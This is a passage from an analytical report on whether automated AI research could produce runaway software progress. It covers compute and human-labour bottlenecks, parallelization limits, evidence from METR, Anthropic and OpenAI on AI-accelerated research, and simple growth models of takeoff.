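When ρ is negative, the labour term L^ρ shrinks as labour grows. It is 0.63 for ten units of labour, 0.25 for a thousand, and close to zero for an enormous workforce. That leaves only the compute term, 0.5, in the brackets, so effort cannot rise above 0.5^(−5), or 32, however much labour is added.

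The ceiling, (1−α)^(1/ρ), is very sensitive to ρ. With equal weights, it is 2 if ρ is −1, 4 if ρ is −0.5, and 1,024 if ρ is −0.1. A modest error in estimating ρ can therefore make a bottleneck that stops almost everything look like one that a company might never notice, or the reverse.

### A large speed-up under a hard ceiling

The last column of the table shows the percentage rise in effort when labour rises by 1%. This effective weight replaces α in the loop gain. If r is 4, the gain starts at 2 and drops below one after labour has grown 243-fold. For any negative ρ, the gain eventually falls below one as long as ideas get harder to find and experiments don't come to need less computing power. In this formula, a shortage of experiments therefore ends runaway growth, though a great deal of progress may come first.

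Much of that room might disappear on the first day of full automation. If labour and computing power have equal weight today, Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour cuts labour's effective weight from 0.5 to 0.2. r would then have to be about 5 for progress to keep accelerating.

Even with the bottleneck, a thousand-fold increase in labour raises effort 10.4-fold in the formula. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, as in the worked example, software progress becomes 5.2 times as fast, and the first year brings 1.9 years of progress. If ρ were zero, the same increase would make progress 11.2 times as fast and bring 3.1 years of progress in the first year. The bottleneck limits effort that would otherwise be unlimited, but it removes only about two-fifths of the first year's progress.

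### What AI companies' spending reveals

Until 2025, people arguing about this had to use values of σ from other industries, mainly from studies of machines and workers in factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

The method relies on the large fall in the price of computing power relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If computing power and researchers are complements, a company should respond by spending a growing share of its research budget on researchers, because it is now short of them. If they are substitutes, it should spend a growing share on computing power.

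The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report just 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu based the price of computing on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

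In these data, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee. This gives an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The estimate is well above one, so computing power and labour look like good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ under a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The useful measure is then the number of such experiments the company can pay for, rather than raw computing power. Models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still shifted their budgets towards computing, as expected if experiments and researchers are complements. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18.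 The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates imply opposite answers about runaway growth. On fixed chips, and in the notation used here, Whitfill and Wu derive these conditions:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for runaway growth |
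|---|---|
| σ above one | λ > β, so r must be above one |
| σ equal to one | αλ > β, so r must be above 1/α |
| σ below one | β must be negative |

If each discovery made the next one easier in this way, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One statistical result favours the pessimistic estimate. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. This isn't decisive, because both versions could be wrong and the pessimistic one has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts the same training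 figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the pessimistic version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

The ratio of research compute to training compute is itself in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. That is nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may define research and training differently. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if it were the same factor every year, but it could badly distort them if it changed over time.

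Whitfill and Wu report that their results are similar in every variation they tried, such as using only DeepMind's data or leaving out 2024. But when they calculated the price of computing differently, the optimistic estimate of σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. By their own conditions, a value below one rules out runaway growth. The bottleneck is still very mild, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 limits effort to about 325 times today's level.

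Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that calls these findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, but they can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones.

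AI researchers might improve those predictions. If experiments a thousandth of the size of the largest training run are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size. A fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether growth runs away. But if AI researchers learned to predict from ever smaller experiments, the number of useful experiments a company could run would keep growing even on a fixed stock of chips.

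### Why Davidson expects the shortage to come late

Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that the need for experiments could eventually limit research, but doubts that it would do so early in a software intelligence explosion. One of his reasons is that the sceptics extrapolate from studies of factories, where the mix of machines and workers changes fairly little, to cases where one input grows a thousand-fold. The factories also use roughly the same kind of worker throughout, whereas researchers in an automated lab would think faster and choose experiments better. The formula represents these improvements only as an increase in the number of researchers.

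Davidson also points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew so quickly that companies could run fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments were the main constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

The argument that would change the mathematics most is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Suppose an improvement halves the computing power needed to train and run a model of a given ability. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers and test twice as many models of that ability. Both inputs have doubled, so research effort doubles at any value of ρ, and the threshold for runaway growth goes back to r = 1.

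However, this argument also lowers the estimate of r. If software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs, it did so in the past too, so the companies' effective supply of experiments grew faster than their stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI gave an r of 0.96 and a loop gain of 0.32. Adding software's growth rate of 1.1 to the growth of experiment compute raises the growth of research effort from 1.15 to 1.89, which lowers r to 0.58. Since software now improves both inputs, the loop gain equals r, so it rises from 0.32 to 0.58, which is still well below one.

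The strongest reply to Davidson concerns the size of experiments. A company at the frontier trains its best model on as many chips as it can spare, so better algorithms make the model more capable but don't make the training run smaller. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, the number of tests depends on chips and time, and better software doesn't increase it. On this view, the past decade is also weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, because some of the gains came from growing training runs, through algorithms that work best at large scale.

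The company could respond by trying to reproduce its best model's ability with fewer and fewer chips, instead of making the model stronger. Each round of tests would then need less computing power than the last. This would give the company a rapidly growing number of AI researchers at today's level, which it could later use to work on more capable systems. The reply therefore seems stronger against an explosion in capability than against an explosion in the number of AI researchers. It also depends on how small a useful experiment can be, and outsiders have no good data on that.

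### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour can also be the scarce input. Chan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If research requires such tasks, progress on all the others eventually stops speeding it up.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem within software. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole model 1.8 times as efficient, and even making it infinitely efficient would only double the model's efficiency. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster,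 and least where checking takes many, such as designing a new kind of model.

Tadepalli builds this problem into a full model of takeoff. In the model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some, and people have to do the rest. Better technology increases both capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a given stock of chips does on those tasks.

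Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 9,000. Tadepalli's central value for σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61. The table shows how much research the company does compared with what its human staff would do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | With AI labour worth 9,000 people | With unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 times | 5.9 times |
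| 75% | 8.4 times | 35 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 366 times |
| 99% | 10 times | 134,000 times |

In the top row, more chips or better efficiency would hardly help, because the human researchers are concentrated on the half of the work that AI can't do. In the bottom row, human labour no longer matters much, but the company still has only 10,000 workers' worth of labour. Letting AI do more kinds of task would just spread the same chips more thinly.

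The slower of the two improvements therefore determines the long-run growth rate, and runaway growth needs both to be fast enough:

Efficiency: λη > β

Capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

As before, η is the percentage by which the work done per chip rises when the technology level rises by 1%. The new exponent, μ (mu), is the percentage by which the same rise shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In words, the AI workforce has to grow faster than new ideas get harder to find, after allowing for duplicated work. The share of human-only tasks also has to shrink fast enough, and faster still when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

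Progress can keep accelerating in this model without full automation. Some tasks always remain for people, but their share can fall quickly enough to sustain the acceleration. In a model that also covers other sectors, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

### Measuring the two conditions

Dividing one side of a condition by the other gives a ratio that works like r, with a threshold of one. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of software efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

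Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days. To convert horizons into a share of research work, Tadepalli estimates how much of that work consists of long tasks, using 96 software and research tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

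Some of that progress came from larger training runs, which wouldn't continue on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the progress to software, which gives a capability ratio of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In other words, whenever total research done doubles, the human share of the work shrinks by a factor of about 2.5.

The data behind this apparently comfortable margin are weak. The estimate of how much work lies in long tasks comes from the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while a research project can last for months. Including every task longer than one hour lowers the ratio from 3.45 to about 1.4. No one has measured σ for research tasks, and Tadepalli's central value comes from a model of the whole economy. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, the ratio would also be about 1.4. With both changes, it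 falls to roughly 0.5, and human labour becomes a binding constraint.

Still, efficiency is more likely to be the limiting factor. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published estimates, and efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of them.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough, so growth runs away | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
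| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations above the threshold, given ranges chosen to span the published estimates. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the chance of a software intelligence explosion. Nobody has shown that values within those ranges are as likely as the simulation assumes. The data are also noisy, describe the past, and come from different periods.

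The figure depends heavily on how Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth. The growth rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of how fast the cost of running AI models has fallen, which is the quantity the model requires, and the other half goes to three estimates for training. Using only the running-cost estimate would raise the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 1.36. The median simulation sits almost exactly at the threshold, so a change of that size would move many simulations across it.

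The model also leaves out experiment compute, so the 49% does not account for the shortage that Whitfill and Wu investigate. Other omissions might lead the model to understate the chance of an explosion. For example, if AI systems became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on that one task. The result is best read as evidence that historical trends put software close to the threshold, and that efficiency deserves the most careful measurement.

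### Can research be divided among ever more workers?

Both bottlenecks involve an input that AI labour can't replace. Even with enough chips and no tasks reserved for people, a company might be unable to organise so much research at once. The Jones law allows for duplicated work through λ, but keeps λ constant. At λ = 0.4, every doubling of the workforce makes progress 1.32 times as fast, whether the workforce grows from ten to twenty or from a billion to two billion. Under this law, a company with enough researchers could make a decade's progress in an afternoon.

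Trammell considers this implausible because research differs from ordinary production. Doubling everything in a factory can always produce twice as many of the same goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing of value, because making a discovery twice is no more useful than making it once. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different useful parts and combine the results.

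A company also couldn't avoid the problem by trying everything at once. Trammell imagines a model with ten trillion adjustable numbers, each either zero or one. Storing all the possible versions would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. More chips let them run more experiments side by side, but don't make any one experiment finish sooner.

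Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort an organisation can use at one time. Below the ceiling, the Jones law works as usual. Above it, λ effectively falls to zero, and extra researchers add nothing. The ceiling depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, meaning tools and methods for dividing and coordinating work, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Better technology raises the ceiling, but finding it also takes research.

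Whether automated research leads to an explosion then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than ideas get harder to find, an explosion still happens, but it comes later and builds more slowly. If it only just keeps up with the increasing difficulty of ideas, progress may be faster than today's but won't keep accelerating.

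If research consists only of thinking and r is 1.6, growth can run away only if the ceiling rises at least 1.54-fold (2^(1/1.6)) each time software efficiency doubles. If r is 1.1, the ceiling has to rise at least 1.88-fold, so a company just above the old threshold of one needs a ceiling that rises almost as fast as its software efficiency. If r is below one, growth doesn't run away even without a ceiling.

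As with experiments, a ceiling can rule out runaway growth but still allow a very large jump. If a company could use at most 100 times today's research effort, a λ of 0.7 would let progress start at up to 25 times today's pace.

Past data provide little evidence about the ceiling. Trammell thinks most fields have been short of researchers rather than ways to organise them, so their data come from below it. Those data can still show that r is too low for an explosion, but a high r is no longer enough to show that one would follow.

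Trammell's argument is about the number of researchers, but AI could speed up research in other ways. Each system could become more intelligent, and companies wouldn't lose AI researchers to competing start-ups as they now lose people. Copies of one model currently share the same biases, but developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Variety could matter a lot, since Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

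Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion, both for these reasons and because coordination can improve. The explosion may come later than the standard models imply, and their forecasts of its date will be incomplete until someone measures how quickly the ceiling rises.

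## Is the feedback loop inside AI companies already strong enough to sustain itself?

By 2026, AI systems were doing a visible part of the research at AI companies alongside people. Economists can therefore try to measure the feedback loop while it runs, instead of inferring r from historical data. The most careful attempt implies a loop gain a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, but its data are so weak that the true gain could be far lower, or above the threshold of one.

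### Three factors

Cunningham and colleagues split the loop gain into three factors:

loop gain = (returns to research) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (AI capability gained from better software)

If the product is greater than one, progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no staff or chips.

They set the first factor, r, to 1 because software efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. To estimate the third factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, the score rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, or 6.5 points when it grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). They assume that an improvement in software efficiency raises the score as much as the same proportional increase in training compute.

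Almost no evidence exists on the second factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must add about 15% to research output. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to have made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

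The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff now get four times as much done with AI, as they reported in a 2026 survey, each of those points added about 9% to their productivity (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

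Cunningham and colleagues make only this comparison, but their figures also imply a loop gain. A fourfold increase over 16 points gives a second factor of ln(4)/16, or 0.087, so the loop gain is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. A gain of that size would eventually make software progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be with no feedback, as long as staff and computing power kept growing. Both the gain and the speedup are inferred from the paper's figures and are only as reliable as their inputs.

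### How far the estimate could move

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Loop gain | Eventual effect on software progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 2.3 times as fast |
| AI raises research output 2-fold, not 4-fold | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| Software efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, not 3-fold | 0.38 | 1.6 times |
| Software efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 1.2 | keeps accelerating |
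| The whole 4-fold gain came from the last 8 points | 1.1 | keeps accelerating |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Even if the fourfold figure is right, research effort only doubles when labour has half the weight, as in the second row.

Two of the other changes push the gain above one. Ho's best guess for software progress is 10-fold a year, and with research effort still tripling, anything above about 7-fold is enough. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to writing most of the code. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. If the early points added nothing and the last eight added everything, the loop has already passed the threshold.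 That case is extreme, but a milder version is quite plausible.

The missing factor can also be estimated from research budgets. Each additional point on the index is equivalent to having about 16% to 35% more AI researchers, and extra AI researchers raise total research effort in proportion to AI labour's share of spending. Even with the most favourable value, that share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. With a share of 10%, the loop gain would be only 0.1 to 0.2. Companies publish almost nothing about this share, so the second method can't yet replace the first, but it suggests that 0.56 may be too high.

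The index may also track the wrong abilities. The feedback loop depends on skills that help with AI research, such as making code run faster, and these could improve sooner than a broad average of benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could be enough for the loop to sustain itself while progress in messier work stayed slow.

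### What Anthropic reports about its own automation

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its work AI has taken over. Besides the share of code that AI writes, it reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

This doesn't mean that research went eight times as fast. Suppose that writing code takes half of an engineer's time, that AI can't speed up the other half, and that every project needs a fixed amount of both kinds of work. Even instant coding would then only double the number of finished projects and the amount of code. An eight-fold rise means that engineers now write more code per project, for instance by testing more variants or building extra tools. The extra code is presumably worth less per line, since they used to manage without it.

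Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. One reply to Kwa describes a team that can now test more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. A company can automate a large part of its work without speeding up much if that part wasn't what limited its progress.

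Surveys of productivity rely on people's own judgments, which are poor. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

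### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR then spent 11 weeks, between August and October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

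This is the best direct evidence that the loop has become strong enough to matter, and it surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Separately, METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

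The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

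Overall progress can double in pace with a loop gain below one. If software supplies half of overall progress and the contribution from chips hasn't changed, a doubling means software progress has tripled. METR credits a fifth of the acceleration to other causes, and without that fifth, software progress is 2.6 times as fast as before. A loop gain of about 0.6, close to the 0.56 from the calibration, would eventually produce that speedup. The agreement is partly luck, given the ranges on both estimates, and a stronger loop that started only recently could have produced the same speedup so far.

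In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 might be a gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had a year earlier, rather than an effect of coding agents. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in 2024, but it did by about the same factor in late 2025.

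Epoch AI notes that the earlier acceleration coincided with several changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. One of the four measures it examined, based on machine-learning puzzles that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

METR's lower figure of 1.4-fold also fits nostalgebraist's account, since a company that is catching up should accelerate more than the industry does. However, METR had internal data that nostalgebraist lacked, and still attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI assistance. A one-time improvement in training would leave Anthropic progressing at a faster but constant rate, whereas a strengthening feedback loop would keep increasing that rate.

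### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI reported a sharper acceleration. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of three is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely continuations. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers try to reduce in pretraining, the first stage of training.

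In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for how well 13 models released since 2022 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February 2026, more than in the four years before. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further increase in computing power should lower log-perplexity by less.

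Software progress may not have become seven times as fast, because larger training runs also reduce loss. Separating the two effects requires knowing how much computing power went into each model, and Cunningham and colleagues say that such data have been scarce since 2024. The earlier rate was also unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, but the gains came from later stages of training, which this measure doesn't capture.

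The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that ordinary human research could explain the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and then used computing power it couldn't use before. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this the hypothesis to beat.

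That seems a fair standard. If two years of delayed improvements arrived within a few months, loss would drop steeply even without help from AI. But if loss keeps falling at the new rate long after OpenAI has used up its backlog, this explanation will look much weaker.

Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the early part of the curve but could hardly create a break in 2026.

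Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write useful code. The feedback loop depends on what finished models can do for researchers, so the loss curve measures only one of its inputs.

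### When inputs surge too

Even if software progress has sped up, to estimate r we also need to know how much research effort grew, and it grew very fast. The share of OpenAI's research compute spent on internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. If total research compute was tripling every year, the computing power behind this AI labour grew about 170-fold in that time.

How much this added to total research effort depends on AI labour's share of spending. Suppose a company's software efficiency used to triple every year and now grows 9-fold, which doubles its growth rate, while the other inputs still triple.

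| AI labour's average share of research spending | Yearly growth in research effort | r from dividing the growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3-fold | 2.0 |
| 5% | 4.8-fold | 1.4 |
| 10% | 7.5-fold | 1.1 |

The same doubling of progress could therefore be evidence of high returns or of hardly any change in returns, depending on a share that companies don't publish.

Even perfect data on effort wouldn't be enough to estimate r at first, because the growth rates would not be steady yet. Just after a surge, the change in pace depends on the duplication penalty, λ, but not on β, and r depends on both. Suppose software efficiency was tripling every year at two companies, and each doubles its pace by suddenly adding AI labour. The two look identical on the day of the surge, even though β is 0.4 at the first and 1.2 at the second. If both then hold their effort constant, after six months the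 first is still progressing at 1.4 times its old pace, while the second has slowed to 0.9 times. OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding effort, so outsiders never see how the pace would change if they stopped.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the loop using the mathematics of delayed feedback. Its central quantity is a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. This is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings back, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If both are constant, this ratio is the loop gain. Spending more speeds up a company's progress without changing its reproduction number, so fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

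In Burtsev's model, when a company crosses the threshold, the change is too small to see in a benchmark chart. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year, β is 0.6, and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research. An extra 1% of efficiency today then grows to an extra 1.05% after a year if the loop gain is 1.1, or shrinks to 0.95% if it is 0.9.

### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

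The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which draws partly on Cunningham and colleagues' model. Naam argues that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That means a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up software progress by only 11% to 25% in the long run. The budget method gives the same range if AI labour accounts for a tenth of research spending, so the estimate isn't unreasonable, though it is well below the one implied by Anthropic's survey.

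Naam also argues that impressive AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. As with chess ratings, how sharp the diminishing returns look depends on the axes. The Epoch index is roughly logarithmic, so a steady climb requires exponentially growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues chart the same models and scores but measure capability as e raised to the power of the score. On that scale, capability grows with the 6.5th power of compute, which looks like enormously increasing returns.

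Naam's estimate of the loop's strength can avoid this weakness because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the product of their factors is the same on any scale of capability. If we measure capability by effective compute, the third factor falls from 6.5 to 1, while the second rises from 0.087 to 0.56. A 1% rise in effective compute then adds 0.56% to research effort, and the loop gain is still 0.56. We can therefore tell whether the loop sustains itself by estimating the whole product, but not from the shape of a benchmark curve.

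Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic and OpenAI's loss figures came out in November. They don't show a runaway, but they make a loop gain as low as 0.1 harder to believe. At that gain, feedback would speed up software progress by about a tenth, far less than the speedup METR attributes to AI. A gain of 0.2 would also be too low unless the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range. Naam expects very rapid progress in any case, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

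### Measurements that could tell the difference

The most useful experiment would directly measure the second factor, how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to do this. A company could give some teams its newest model and others one that scores ten points lower. At 9% per point, the first group would get about 2.4 times as much research done. To reach the threshold, it would have to get more than four times as much done. Even a fairly small trial should detect a difference that large, provided the company counts improvements that make it into later models rather than lines of code.

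Such a trial would be difficult because research takes months to produce results, teams share their discoveries, and a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to deny its best model to half its staff. The company would also have to repeat the trial with each generation of models to see whether the benefit per point is rising towards 15%.

Companies could easily collect some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for research spending on staff, experiments and AI labour over time, the training compute of models released since 2024, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also want software efficiency measured at several scales of training, to show how much of the progress depends on larger training runs. The spending data would let outsiders fill in the unknown column in the OpenAI example.

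Measuring one company at a time could still miss a loop that runs between companies. Burtsev proves that a group of companies can be above the threshold together even when each is below it alone. Suppose two companies each have a loop gain of 0.75, and half of every improvement at one reaches the other through publications, hiring or shared tools. Their combined gain is then about 1.1 (0.75 × 1.5). The calibration doesn't separate effects within a company from effects between companies, because it combines a rate of software progress for the whole field with a productivity survey from one company.

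## Could chips and the wider economy make growth run away even if software alone does not?

AI can also speed up its own progress by helping to design better chips, building the factories that make them, and earning the money that pays for both. Growth might therefore run away even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

### Diminishing returns with and without more machines

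In *Takeoff Speed Simple Asymptotics in a Toy Model*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth asks whether a self-improving AI system would improve exponentially. R is all the research done so far and I is the system's intelligence, which determines how fast it does research:

dR/dt = I, where I = R^(1−ε)

The exponent contains ε (epsilon), which sets how quickly returns diminish. If ε is zero, intelligence grows exponentially. If it is above zero, the solution is:

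I(t) = (1 + εt)^((1−ε)/ε)

Intelligence then grows only as a power of time. It grows linearly when ε is 1/2 and with the square of time when ε is 1/3. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 after a million time steps. Roth concludes that the usual story of an intelligence explosion depends on AI research being a rare kind of task with no diminishing returns, and finds this unlikely.

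Roth's model is the Jones law with a fixed stock of chips, no duplication penalty, and r = 1−ε. It therefore gives the familiar result that progress slows when r is below one.

In a comment on Roth's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the model leaves out investment in more machines. In a more typical growth model, output is technology multiplied by capital, and an economy can spend its output on research or on more capital. With K for machines, A for technology and s for the share of output that goes into machines, this gives:

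dK/dt = s·A·K

dR/dt = (1−s)·A·K, where A = R^r

Machines and research both come out of the same output, so in the long run K is proportional to R. Substituting for K gives:

dR/dt = s·R^(1+r)

The exponent is above one for any positive r, so even weak returns lead to a singularity. Doubling the machines doubles the economy's capacity to build machines and do research, which is enough for exponential growth. Any improvement in technology makes growth faster than exponential.

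For example, suppose r is 0.25, about the estimate for the American economy, and total research takes three years to double at first. With a fixed number of machines, each further doubling takes 68% longer than the one before. If the economy can build more machines, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into 19 years. Christiano accepted that having to build machines, and eventually to extract more raw materials, might make takeoff last years rather than weeks, but he didn't think this changed the conclusion much.

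Christiano also questioned whether linear returns are such a special case. If a typical discovery makes a system 10% more efficient, rather than adding a fixed amount, steady research produces exponential progress without any feedback. Roth agreed that this made linear feedback more plausible.

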